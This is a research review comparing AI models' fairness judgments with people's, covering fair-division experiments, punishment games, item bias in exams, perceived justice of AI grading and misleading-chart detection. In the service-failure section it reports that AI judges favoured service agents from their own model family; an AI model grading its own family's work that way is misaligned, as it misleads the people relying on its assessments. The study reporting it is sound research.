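Hut and Masoero greatly reduced the error in 16 of the experiments by first comparing each agent's behaviour with what its real customer had done before the experiment. Since most of the real effects were small, a forecast of no effect might also have scored well. The correction also depends on records of existing customers, which the designer of a new product doesn't have.

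## Do models and people agree on what is a fair share?

Mathematicians have exact definitions of a fair share, so researchers can measure how strict a person or model is by checking which definitions a share has to meet before that person or model accepts it.

### Testing a pirate's share

The pirate with the trophy and the jacket has a proportional share, because they are worth $73 to him, which is more than $59, a quarter of what the whole treasure is worth to him.

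A stricter test is envy-freeness, which requires that you prefer no one else's bundle to your own. If another pirate holds the diamond ($38), the stone bust ($31) and the necklace ($7), the first pirate values that bundle at $76 and envies its owner, even though his own share is proportional. An envy-free share is always proportional, because if you value nobody's bundle above yours, then yours is worth at least as much to you as the average of all the bundles, which is the proportional share.

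Envy-freeness up to one good allows some envy, as long as removing a single object from the other person's bundle would end it. Here, removing even the cheap necklace cuts that bundle to $69, less than $73.

The weaker test, envy-freeness up to one good, exists because the stricter ones are sometimes impossible to pass. If two pirates find one diamond, one of them gets nothing, so no division is proportional or envy-free. Taking turns to pick objects always passes the weaker test. In each round, you like your pick at least as much as anything a later pirate takes, so you don't envy him. If a pirate picks before you, you don't envy him once his first object is set aside, because each of your picks then comes before his next one.

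A fourth test, the maximin share, is the most you could guarantee yourself if you divided the treasure into four piles and the others left you the worst. For this treasure it is $55. The best arrangement puts the trophy with the necklace, a silver brick and a rum barrel ($55), and the other piles are worth $58, $61 and $62. A share worth $56 would pass this test even though it is less than a quarter of the total.

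People seem to care about this last threshold. In the pirate experiment, Hosseini and colleagues showed one group only their own bundles and asked whether the share was acceptable. These participants accepted shares just below the maximin level much less often than larger ones. Above that level, acceptance rates did not differ significantly, even between a share that barely passed and one worth half the treasure.

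### The same 1,500 questions

The experiment had 150 participants in five groups, and each person judged ten divisions. Han and colleagues asked each model the same 1,500 questions in the same order, and kept the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer as the person it was paired with, and how often its usual answer to a question matched the most common human answer.

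| Model | Agreement with individuals | Agreement with the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% |

Phi-4, a small model, agreed with people most. The three models that Han and colleagues class as advanced reasoners (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) all did worse, so agreement was no higher in newer and stronger models.

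For comparison, the researchers calculated a baseline score for always giving the most common human answer to each question. This baseline matches 81% of individual answers and, by definition, 100% of the most common answers. Phi-4 scores 14 points below it in the first column and 18 in the second, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 26 and 40 points below. The comparison in the first column is only approximate, because the 81% comes from 310 answers set aside for testing.

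The baseline is also too high, because it uses the same people's answers to find the majority and to score it. Only about four people answered each question. If four people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, the majority answer would still match 69% of their answers on average. So even a perfect judge of what people think might not reach 81%. The second column has a related weakness, since a majority among four people can easily arise by chance.

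### Where people and models disagree

Across all questions, people accepted 81% of envy-free shares, 66% of proportional shares and 46% of those that passed only the maximin test. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 100%, 47% and 0.7%, respectively. Han and colleagues conclude that models rank the criteria much as people do but are stricter, since people accept the weaker guarantees about half the time and advanced reasoning models almost never do.

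The "about half the time" figure averages two very different results. The next table separates people who were asked whether their share was acceptable from those asked whether they would keep it or swap. Both groups could see every pirate's bundle. The figures are estimates from Han and colleagues' statistical model, and each human figure is based on 60 answers.

| Type of share | Acceptable? People | Acceptable? Gemini 2.5 Pro | Keep it? People | Keep it? Gemini 2.5 Pro |
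|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 94% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Proportional | 99% | 57% | 44% | 27% |
| Less than a quarter, but passes the maximin test | 82% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Less than a quarter, by no more than one object | 91% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Envy-free only up to one good | 64% | 8% | 10% | 0% |

People and Gemini both usually swap their share for a better one when offered, but they differ on which shares are acceptable. People often call a share acceptable even when they want someone else's. Gemini sometimes does this when the share is proportional, but hardly ever when it meets only a weaker fairness guarantee. Han and colleagues warn that an AI negotiating for a person could therefore turn down a deal the person would have taken. They add that the weaker guarantees matter most when no perfectly fair division exists.

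Models' judgments matched people's most often where people agreed with each other. Among people who saw only their own bundle, Phi-4's estimated agreement was 94% for shares worth at least half the treasure and 87% for those just below the maximin level. It was 59% for proportional shares and 35% for those that passed only the maximin test. A high average score could therefore come mostly from cases where people already agree.

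People were also less predictable than models when swapping. One group knew how much each of the other pirates valued the bundles, so they could see who would gain from a trade. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, people made it 48% of the time and the models 80% to 85%. When a swap would make the other pirate better off but themselves worse off, people made it 17% of the time, while six of the seven models never did.

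Han and colleagues see the second result as consistent with concern for others. Some of it may be carelessness, because participants earned a dollar whatever they chose, and turning down a trade that helps both sides is not obviously generous. A model that reproduced human answers perfectly would also have to reproduce any careless mistakes.

### Changing the question

Seeing everyone's bundles made people more likely to accept their share, but made some models less likely to. Among shares of the types shown to both groups, people accepted 80% when they saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6 Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 19%, which Han and colleagues attribute to the full view revealing a bundle the model would prefer. Phi-4's rate rose, as people's did, but by much more, from 36% to 69%.

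Small changes in wording also affected the models' answers. Models accepted fewer divisions when the researchers replaced "acceptable" with "fair", or asked about the "allocation" instead of "your share".

To find out why, the researchers examined the written reasoning of three models and had another model label the criterion behind each answer. When the models saw only their own bundle, 75% to 100% of their answers relied mainly on proportionality. When they were offered a swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A second labelling model agreed on the criterion for 78% of answers, which is good enough to show a broad pattern but not to judge individual answers. A company that builds a model into a benefits or scheduling system may therefore choose its standard of fairness by accident when it words the question.

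Han and colleagues also replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and report that this made little difference overall, but there were some large exceptions. Phi-4, shown only its own bundle, accepted every proportional share of pirate treasure but only 27% of such shares when refugees were dividing disaster supplies. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a generous person cut its acceptance of shares worth at least half the total from 100% to 37%. A generous person might reasonably refuse too large a share, but this means a persona can change a model's answers in ways a designer might not expect.

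### Paying to punish an unfair split

The pirates had nothing at stake, whereas *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested fairness with a game in which people could lose a little money by objecting. One player divides 30 points between himself and a second player. A third player, unaffected by the split, has 10 points and can spend some of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 and the cost of punishing from 0 to 9 points, which made 60 combinations.

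The researchers compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model once for each participant, giving it that person's age, gender and psychological test scores.

People punished more often as the split became less equal, and less often as punishment became more costly. The models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high, so they punished a one-point departure from equality almost as often as a five-point one. Higher costs reduced punishment less in the models than in people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more often when it cost more.

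This resembles the pirate results, in which people's acceptance fell gradually while most models' dropped abruptly. But people in the punishment game didn't have much to lose either, since ten points were worth 0.1 yuan, between one and two US cents. With larger sums, people might be even more sensitive to cost, which would widen the gap.

The reasoning models did better here than in the pirate study. Liu and colleagues found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 matched people more closely than the other two models, mainly because they took more account of cost. In the pirate study, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people least of the seven models, so matching people on one fairness task is weak evidence that a model will match them on another.

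People who first rated their feelings about the split punished more often than people who solved a maths problem instead. Asking models about their feelings also made them punish more, and for three of the four models the effect was larger than for people. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models use something like emotion in their decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just described a split as upsetting tends to choose an action that fits the description.

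### When the model divides the goods

In both of those experiments, the model judged a division that someone else had made. Making the division is harder, because several kinds of fairness can conflict. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates this with two people, here called Ann and Ben, who value three goods as follows.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
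|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

No division of the three goods is best by every measure. Giving Ann good 1 and Ben good 2, and throwing good 3 away, is envy-free and leaves Ann with 45 and Ben with 40. Giving Ann good 3 and Ben good 1 leaves both with 35, but Ann would rather have Ben's good. Giving Ann goods 1 and 3 and Ben good 2 produces the highest total, 120, but Ben gets 40 and envies Ann. Giving Ann good 1 and Ben the other two is best for whoever is worse off, and leaves Ann with 45 and Ben with 65.

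The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro problems of this kind from a 2007 questionnaire and compared the models' answers with people's. People often chose the division that made everyone's satisfaction as equal as possible, but the models rarely did unless that division was also envy-free. When there was also money to divide, people often used it to reduce inequality, and GPT-4o was the only model that did the same.

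When GPT-4o and Claude had to choose the fairest division from a list, however, they consistently preferred equal outcomes, as people tend to. So their own divisions may have reflected difficulty in finding an equal one as much as a different idea of fairness. Claude, for example, often gave each person the single good they valued most and discarded the rest if necessary. This method is easy to work out and often avoids envy.

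Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested later versions of the same problem on many more cases, including thousands of randomly generated ones and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate the goods "fairly". On the generated cases, the models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value, but scored only 17% to 36% on a scale where 100% means envy-free up to one good. A standard algorithm scored 100% on that scale and still achieved 86% of the highest total value.

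These models seem to have taken "fair" to mean giving things to whoever values them most, even if someone else ends up with little. Briefly changing the context, for example to siblings dividing heirlooms, made almost no difference. When the researchers described envy-freeness up to one good as a mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness, GPT-4o and Gemini stuck to it better in the cases where it conflicted most with a high total value.

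As recipients in the pirate study, models accepted only 4% to 34% of the shares that were envy-free only up to one good, compared with 39% for people. Yet when models planned divisions for other people, they left those people with many reasons to envy each other's shares. The models in the planning study date from 2024 and had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may explain some of the contrast. Avoiding envy requires comparing whole bundles, while giving each good to the highest bidder takes one comparison per good. Cookson and colleagues collected no human judgments, so their results show how the models applied the word "fair" but not whether the people affected would have objected. People can also care about how a decision is reached, apart from who gets what.

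### How averaging can create agreement

Averages can make models look more consistent, and more like people, than they are. In the pirate study, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 both accepted about 35% of shares, averaged across the acceptability and swap questions. But switching to the swap question raised R1's rate by 21 points and cut Gemma's by 14.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found a more serious case in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical harm, and asked which was worse. The pairs came in six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, making 12 sets for each model. They then tested whether the answers were transitive, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C. If a model's answers are not transitive, no ranking can describe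 them.

An invented example shows how an average can produce a ranking that was never there.

| Chance that the model picks the first as worse | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B over C | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| A over C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In set 1 the choices are circular, with A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In set 2 the ranking is B, A, C. The averages give the ranking A, B, C, which appears in neither set.

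The same thing happened with the real models. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking even loosely, and only 8 fitted one firmly. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

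The researchers took the models' answers before any written reasoning, so models that reason first might be steadier. The study was also about moral wrongs rather than how to divide goods, but any study that pools answers across questions can have the same problem. In the exam research, averaging a model's forecasts over several prompts made them more accurate when checked against real students' results. But an average is misleading as a prediction of how the model will answer a single question, such as whether to accept a particular offer.

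### What would people accept?

Most of these results concern what models themselves accept, punish or choose. A strict model may still predict correctly that people would be more lenient, so GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals don't show that it would predict refusals from people. A lenient model might also wrongly predict how many people would be as lenient.

Liu and colleagues came closer to making a forecast, because they gave each model a real participant's profile and treated its decisions as those of a simulated respondent. The profiles made the models behave more like people but did not remove the jump at 16:14.

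In the pirate study's closest test to a forecast, Han and colleagues trained two models on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on the other 310. Phi-4's agreement with individuals rose from 46% to 73%, still below the 81% from always giving the most common answer. It had scored 67% on the full set, where it could see its earlier answers. On the acceptability questions with all bundles in view, the trained Phi-4 said yes every time. That matched 80% of people when the other pirates' valuations were hidden and 64% when they were shown, but identical answers can't distinguish a good share from a bad one. Gemma's overall agreement fell from 56% to 50%, mainly because it did badly on swaps. The researchers suspect that their dataset is too small.

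Far fewer studies ask models to infer people's judgments of fairness. Claure, Moosa and Vázquez (2025) do so in *Inferring Human Fairness Judgments with Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, but people dealing with robots is too different a setting from pirate treasure for a direct comparison.

People's responses are at least partly predictable. Liu and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the human punishment data, and it predicted 77% of decisions from the size of the split, the cost and the person's reported feelings. In the pirate experiment, Hosseini and colleagues found that when people saw only their own bundle, the best predictor was the fraction of the treasure they received. When people were offered a trade, the best predictor was the most they could gain by swapping.

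A researcher could test real forecasts against existing data by describing the experiment to a current model and asking it to fill in the human columns of the earlier table. Four answers per question are too few to check a forecast for a single treasure, but 60 answers for each type of share give a margin of error of at most about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a forecast that 82% of people will accept a maximin share from a forecast that nobody will. Mediators could make the same forecasts to provide the missing human baseline.

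A good score on that test would apply mainly to people like those in the sample, experienced online workers in the United States and Canada. Hosseini and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's preferences among principles of fairness varied with culture. The Chinese punishment data suggest that people's responses change gradually and models' abruptly outside North America too, but the two experiments used different tasks, so they can't show how the two populations differ. The pirates also don't differ in wealth, in how much of the digging they did or in whether they have a family to feed. In a real dispute over an inheritance or a bonus, people may argue most about those differences.

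## Can models spot tests and procedures that people will find unfair?

When a university place or a job depends on an exam, people judge how they were tested as well as the result. Testing organisations also check fairness statistically, by comparing how different groups answer each question. Their findings can differ from what the people affected consider fair.

Suppose a reading test includes a passage about a house fire. The passage may pass the statistical check because every group of students does equally well on it, but a child who has lost a home will still be upset, and the parents may complain. Now suppose one maths question is much harder for girls than for boys who are equally good at maths. Nobody in the exam hall will notice, because students see only their own answers.

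### Equal ability, unequal chances

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. A lower average score for one group is not enough to show DIF, since that group may have had worse teaching. A common way to test for it is to fit this formula to the answers:

log-odds of success = a + b × ability + c × group

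The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. "Group" is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The number *a* reflects how easy the item is, *b* is how steeply success rises with ability, and *c* is the DIF.

Suppose that 70% of one group and 55% of the other answer correctly at the same ability level. The log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, a gap of about 0.65. The formula assumes that this gap is the same at every ability level, but the gap in percentages varies. For example, at a level where 95% of the first group answer correctly, about 91% of the second do.

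Testing programmes often multiply the gap by 2.35 and call a result of at least 1 "intermediate" and at least 1.5 "large", if the sample is big enough to rule out chance. The gap of 0.65 in the example becomes about 1.5, but with only 100 students in each group, the margin of error on the original gap would be nearly 0.6. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) ran a DIF check on 45 students and got a gap of 77 for one question, which is far too large to be a real difference.

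DIF can also miss a disadvantage that is the same on every question. Researchers usually estimate ability from the same test, so the affected group would look less able and no question would stand out.

### Predicting DIF from the wording

Because DIF checks need so many students, a model that could predict DIF from a question's text would be useful. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, tried this with 42,180 English and maths questions that US students in grades 3 to 11 had answered. The question writers had followed rules against bias, and only about 6% of the questions showed intermediate or greater DIF between girls and boys.

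The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) DeBERTa, a language model that can classify text but doesn't write replies, separately for each of eight pairs of groups. They kept about a tenth of the questions for the final test. The model predicted how likely each question was to favour one group, the other or neither. The researchers then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction.

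The table gives R², the share of the variation in DIF that the predictions account for, where 1 would be perfect.

| Groups compared | R² | Some words linked to an advantage for the first group | Some words linked to an advantage for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls / boys | 0.32 | summarize, inference, feelings | growth, rounded, nearest |
| Asian / White | 0.20 | spelling, punctuated, multiplication | two, sentence, Karen |
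| Hispanic / White | 0.16 | quotient, equation, product | rounded, shade, underlined |
| Poorer / other students | 0.12 | irrational, box, select | equal, measure, degrees |
| Black / White | 0.11 | fraction, decimal, equation | kilograms, clock, John |
| With / without disabilities | 0.11 | unknown, equation, size | argumentative, farm, club |
| English learners / other students | 0.08 | from, equations | read, sentence, meaning |

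For Native American and White students, R² was only 0.04. An average of 166 Native American students had answered each question, so the DIF figures were mostly noise. A working predictor would help most with small groups like this one. Noise doesn't explain the poor result for English learners, since a rough calculation from the published error figures suggests that it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in their DIF. The model didn't see reading passages, pictures or audio, which may matter a great deal to someone still learning English.

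Many of the flagged words name the skill the question is meant to test. "Summarize", for example, tends to appear in writing questions, and Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same overall score. An invented example shows how this produces DIF. A test has 10 writing questions and 30 others, and the typical girl and the typical boy both get 28 right. The girl gets 8 writing questions and 20 others right, while the boy gets 6 and 22. Her advantage on writing (80% against 60%) counts as large DIF, but his advantage on the rest (73% against 67%) is negligible because it is spread over three times as many questions. The check therefore flags only the writing questions. Deleting them would remove the DIF, but the test would no longer measure writing.

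Some of the other words are harder to justify. Names such as John, Karen and Aaron tended to favour White students. In one question, the phrase "dog walks" favoured students without disabilities, possibly because some disabled students can't walk a dog. Words such as "a" and "is" look like noise. The word scores were also unstable. For gender, two training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced scores that correlated at 0.60, so the researchers averaged them. They did not test whether removing a word from a question reduced the gap between groups of real students.

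### What this means for automated fairness review

The most sensible use of such a model is to flag words for a human reviewer, who still has to decide whether each one is part of the subject or an unnecessary obstacle. Maeda and Lu also warn that a model trained on carefully vetted questions may miss blatant bias in questions written by AI.

A follow-up study, *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026), concludes that human review remains essential for finding problems of bias, sensitivity and accessibility. The researchers trained a system on 52,759 questions to predict which ones a testing programme had permanently rejected for any reason. The system used each question's text and a short critique written by a small language model. It caught 64% of the rejected questions, but only 27% of those rejected over bias, sensitivity or accessibility. Most of those were English questions,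 and the system also flagged 17% of the acceptable English questions, so it was not much better at finding these problems than flagging questions at random. The researchers knew the reason for only 19% of the rejections, and a larger model that could read the passages might do better.

Human reviewers also have to guess what will bother test-takers. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024) describes how the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, has people check AI-written material for topics that might upset or distract test-takers. Its developers also survey test-takers about what they would like to read, which is worthwhile because experts may be too generous. In the study by Wróblewska and colleagues, experts gave an exam written by GPT-4o an average of 4.5 stars out of 5, while the students who took it gave it 3.8.

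### What people want from a procedure

Psychologists measure perceived fairness with questionnaires. A standard one, which Jason Colquitt published in 2001, distinguishes four kinds of justice. The example statements below are invented.

| Kind of justice | What people judge | Example for an exam |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Whether the result is what they deserve | "My grade reflects the quality of my work." |
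| Procedural | Whether the process is consistent, unbiased and accurate, and gives them a chance to be heard | "The examiners applied the same rules to everyone." |
| Interpersonal | Whether they get respectful treatment | "The staff were polite to me." |
| Informational | Whether they get an honest and adequate explanation | "The examiners explained how they marked my answers." |

People say how strongly they agree with several statements of each kind, and researchers average the answers. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) adapted Colquitt's statements to hiring and bail decisions, and separately asked whether such decisions were fair overall. People may also object to a test that seems irrelevant to its purpose. Someone applying for a driving job would probably accept a road test but might resent a personality quiz, even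 if the quiz predicted accidents equally well.

Surveys show that accurate AI grading and good results do not always satisfy students. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites an experiment with a program that graded mathematical proofs about as accurately as people did. Students who used it wrote better proofs, but only about half said they were satisfied with it. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), 42 students on a course with AI grading became more open to it over the term, but felt strongly that they should be able to ask a person to review their grade.

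In *Humanizing AI Grading* (Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté, 2026), how fair students found AI grading depended on how the researchers asked. The researchers gave 27 students a second set of grades and feedback on a programming project, this time from ChatGPT. The students rated the AI grading 4.2 out of 5 for fairness when asked about it on its own. But when they compared it with the teaching assistants' grading, 60% said the assistants' feedback was fairer, even though the AI had given higher grades. Some complained that the AI had missed large parts of their work. With so few students, the 60% could easily be 45% or 75%.

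In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose a framework to explain why an algorithm can pass a formal fairness test and still seem unjust. One such test, demographic parity, requires that an algorithm select the same proportion of each group. A company could pass it by shortlisting 10% of men and 10% of women, yet still seem unjust because it gives nobody a reason or a way to appeal.

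The framework's main hypothesis is that people judge a system against their own mental model of how it works, which may be wrong. They may study the system carefully or rely on quick cues, such as whether they trust the institution that runs it. In the research on AI graders, for example, students believed that an automatic grader marked more answers wrong than a person would, and were less satisfied as a result. If the hypothesis is right, an AI model could describe exactly how a procedure works and still predict people's reactions badly, because those reactions also depend on people's mistaken beliefs about the procedure. Lindermayr and colleagues have not tested the framework yet, and plan to start with interviews.

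### Can models predict the ratings?

No one seems to have published a test of whether a model can predict how fair students or job applicants will find an exam, grading system or hiring procedure. The closest evidence comes from customer complaints and police stops, where people rated how someone else was treated.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 200 simulated conversations between an AI service agent and an AI playing a dissatisfied customer. They used three justice scales from 1 to 5, including one for "interactional" justice, which covers how the agent treated the customer. GPT-5 rated the same conversations.

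| | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and the average human rating (rank correlation) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| One person and another (average rank correlation) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5's average error, in points | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

GPT-5 looks as good as a person here partly because it was compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's. The ratings of a fourth person as consistent as the other three would correlate with that average at roughly 0.84 to 0.88, slightly better than GPT-5's. GPT-5's result is still strong, but no real customers were involved, so it shows only that GPT-5 judges conversations much as outside observers do. Ng and colleagues also found that each of four AI judges favoured service agents from its own model family, though GPT-5 did so only slightly. A company that uses the same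 model to handle complaints and to check whether customers were treated fairly may therefore overestimate how fairly it treats them.

People with different experiences may also judge the same treatment differently. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) collected 1,362 annotations from 27 people who rated how respectful officers and drivers had been during stops in Los Angeles. Five raters had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or imprisoned, and 20 had neither experience. The researchers gave a small Qwen model the transcript of a stop and a description of the rater, and asked it to predict that person's rating from 1 to 5.

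The model did poorly until the researchers trained it on real ratings. After training, its average error in predicting ratings of officers' respect was about 0.35 points for the two raters with a record of arrest or prison, 0.74 for those from law enforcement and 0.57 for those with neither background. The first two raters' scores varied less, which made them easier to predict, so the low error for them is weaker evidence of the model's skill.

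The raters' experience of the justice system was related to their ratings, but their race, gender and age made no significant difference. The two raters who had been arrested or imprisoned rated officers about half a point more respectful than the raters with neither background did. A model relying on stereotypes would probably have predicted the opposite. Two people can't represent everyone with a criminal record, but the result shows why a demographic label in a prompt is a poor substitute for data from that group.

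A model can also judge something unfair, as people do, but miss how much people's judgments differ. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated someone who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who performed surgery. People rated this person as unfair, and so did GPT-4o and Claude. But Claude mostly gave the lowest possible score, so its answers would have been little help in predicting how many people would be more lenient.

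A proper test would use a real exam or hiring procedure and ask the people who went through it to rate it on the justice scales, before and after they learned their results. Some of them would get a version with one change, such as a right to appeal or an explanation of the marking. A model would predict the ratings for each version and each group without seeing the answers. With 200 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about ten percentage points, small enough to detect a substantial effect. Teachers or recruiters should make the same predictions as a human baseline.

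For an exam, researchers could also calculate the DIF of each question, ask students which questions they found unfair, and have the model predict the two results separately. If its two lists were nearly the same, the model would probably be missing either questions that people resent but that show no statistical gap, such as the one about the house fire, or questions with a gap that nobody notices.

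## Can models tell what will mislead people?

Researchers can check whether something misled people more easily than whether people found it fair, because they can compare people's beliefs with the facts. But a test can measure three abilities, and only one of them concerns what people believe. The abilities are easiest to tell apart using the bar chart from the start of this report, in which sales rise from 50 to 52 on an axis that begins at 48.

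| Ability | Question for the model | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the chart | How much did sales rise? | The data: 4% |
| Recognising the device | What, if anything, is misleading here? | A list of known tricks: the cut axis |
| Predicting people | What share of viewers will think sales roughly doubled? | The viewers' own answers |

If a bar chart compares 50 with 52 and its axis starts at *s*, the second bar is (52 − *s*)/(50 − *s*) times as tall as the first. That is 1.04 times when the axis starts at 0, 1.2 times at 40, twice at 48 and three times at 49. A short program could flag every chart with a ratio far from the true one, but it couldn't determine how many viewers go by the height of the bars and how many read the numbers.

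### Charts that fool models

Most chart benchmarks test the first ability. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), for example, gives web agents 140 tasks twice, once with a sound chart and once with a misleading one.

Models from 2023 and 2024 were easy to fool. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them with questions about 143 misleading charts. On average they answered 26.4% correctly, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. On CALVI, a set of charts designed to test people, human accuracy fell from 80% on sound charts to 39% on misleading ones, and the models' accuracy fell from 52% to 24%.

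People and models don't always misread the same charts. When a chart had two vertical axes with different scales, people answered only 16% of questions correctly, while the models answered about 36% correctly. When a chart showed amounts as areas, people got about 92% right and the models got 7%. A designer who used these models' mistakes to predict people's would have worried more about the areas than the double axes.

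Newer models still lose accuracy on misleading charts. *ChartAttack* had models design such charts, and 19 other models lost an average of 17 percentage points on them. People who saw the misleading charts answered 71.9% of questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for those who saw sound ones. People scored much lower on CALVI, at 39%, so how often misleading charts mislead people depends heavily on the charts.

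The model that altered each chart also named the wrong answer the change was meant to produce, in effect predicting what readers would wrongly believe. Other models that had answered correctly from the original chart switched to that wrong answer only 11% of the time when shown the altered one. The human accuracy figures don't show whether people gave the intended wrong answer or a different one.

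Tonglet and colleagues had three models copy the data from misleading charts into a table and then answer from the table alone, which raised the models' accuracy by 15 to 20 points. But the table leaves out the picture that misleads people, so the method doesn't help a model predict their mistakes.

### Naming the trick

The June 2026 experiments by Seto and colleagues tested the second ability. They gave three models 2,855 misleading charts from *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, a 2025 benchmark, and 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading element. The prompt defined the possible tricks. The models had to list every trick they found in a chart, or return an empty list.

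A model's score is the number of items that appear in both its list and the answer key, divided by the number of different items across the two. If a chart has one trick, a model scores 1 for naming it alone, 0.5 for naming it along with one wrong item, and 0 for missing it. The second and third columns below count the combinations of trick and chart type, such as cherry-picking in line charts, on which a model's typical score was close to 1 or close to 0.

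| Model | Combinations near 1 | Combinations near 0 | False alarms per misleading chart | False alarms per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 | 17 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Claude did best overall, but it was the most likely to miss a type of trick entirely. Gemini did so less often, probably because it flagged so much that it often included the right item along with several wrong ones. A designer who had already repaired a chart would still get about one complaint from Claude and two from Gemini. The most common false alarm across the three models was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste.

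The models did relatively well on faults visible in the chart, such as a missing legend, a reversed axis, or so many points that they cover each other. All three did poorly on cherry-picked data in line charts and on unsuitable grouping of data in bar, line and area charts. Yearly totals, for example, can hide a collapse in the last three months. To spot these faults, a reader has to think about data that the chart leaves out. The models also did poorly on several tricks in pie charts.

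Seto and colleagues dropped two kinds of trick, hidden uncertainty and missing data, because those charts did not look misleading without the questions that came with them. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes cases where a chart misleads only people who use it to answer a particular question.

Claude scored lowest of the three models at reading ordinary charts and highest at naming the tricks in misleading ones, which suggests that the two abilities are separate. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scoring program marked some of Claude's long but correct answers on the reading test as wrong. There is also no human baseline for the naming task.

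### How many people will fall for it?

Bharti, Cheng and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether models can tell what will mislead people in *CHARTOM*. They made 56 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in a sound and a manipulated version, and had 68 university students answer a question about every chart. One bar chart shows 250 dogs adopted in 2018 and 300 in 2019. The question asks how many bags of food the 2019 dogs will eat in their lifetimes if the 2018 dogs eat a million. The right answer is 1.2 million. In the manipulated version the axis starts at 240, so a reader who compares the heights of the bars would say 6 million.

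The researchers then showed models each chart and its question, and asked what fraction of typical university students the chart would mislead. The correct answer was the share of students who had got the question wrong, and that share varied a great deal.

| Manipulation | Wrong answers, sound version | Wrong answers, manipulated version |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart, inconsistent horizontal axis | 5% | 92% |
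| Line chart, two vertical axes | 19% | 84% |
| Line chart, upside-down vertical axis | 3% | 83% |
| Bar chart, cut vertical axis | 31% | 53% |
| Bar chart, 3D effect | 11% | 48% |
| Bar chart, compressed vertical axis | 76% | 69% |
| Map, reversed colour scale | 2% | 15% |

The cut axis, probably the best-known trick, caused fewer wrong answers than several others. But the students had to work out a number, and a viewer can get the number right and still come away with the impression that adoptions soared. That may be why Yang and colleagues, who measured impressions, found that cut axes affected most of their participants. The compressed bars show another weakness of the answer key, because three-quarters of the students got the question wrong even with the sound chart, so most of those mistakes had nothing to do with the trick. It would be better to predict the difference in error rates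 between the two versions.

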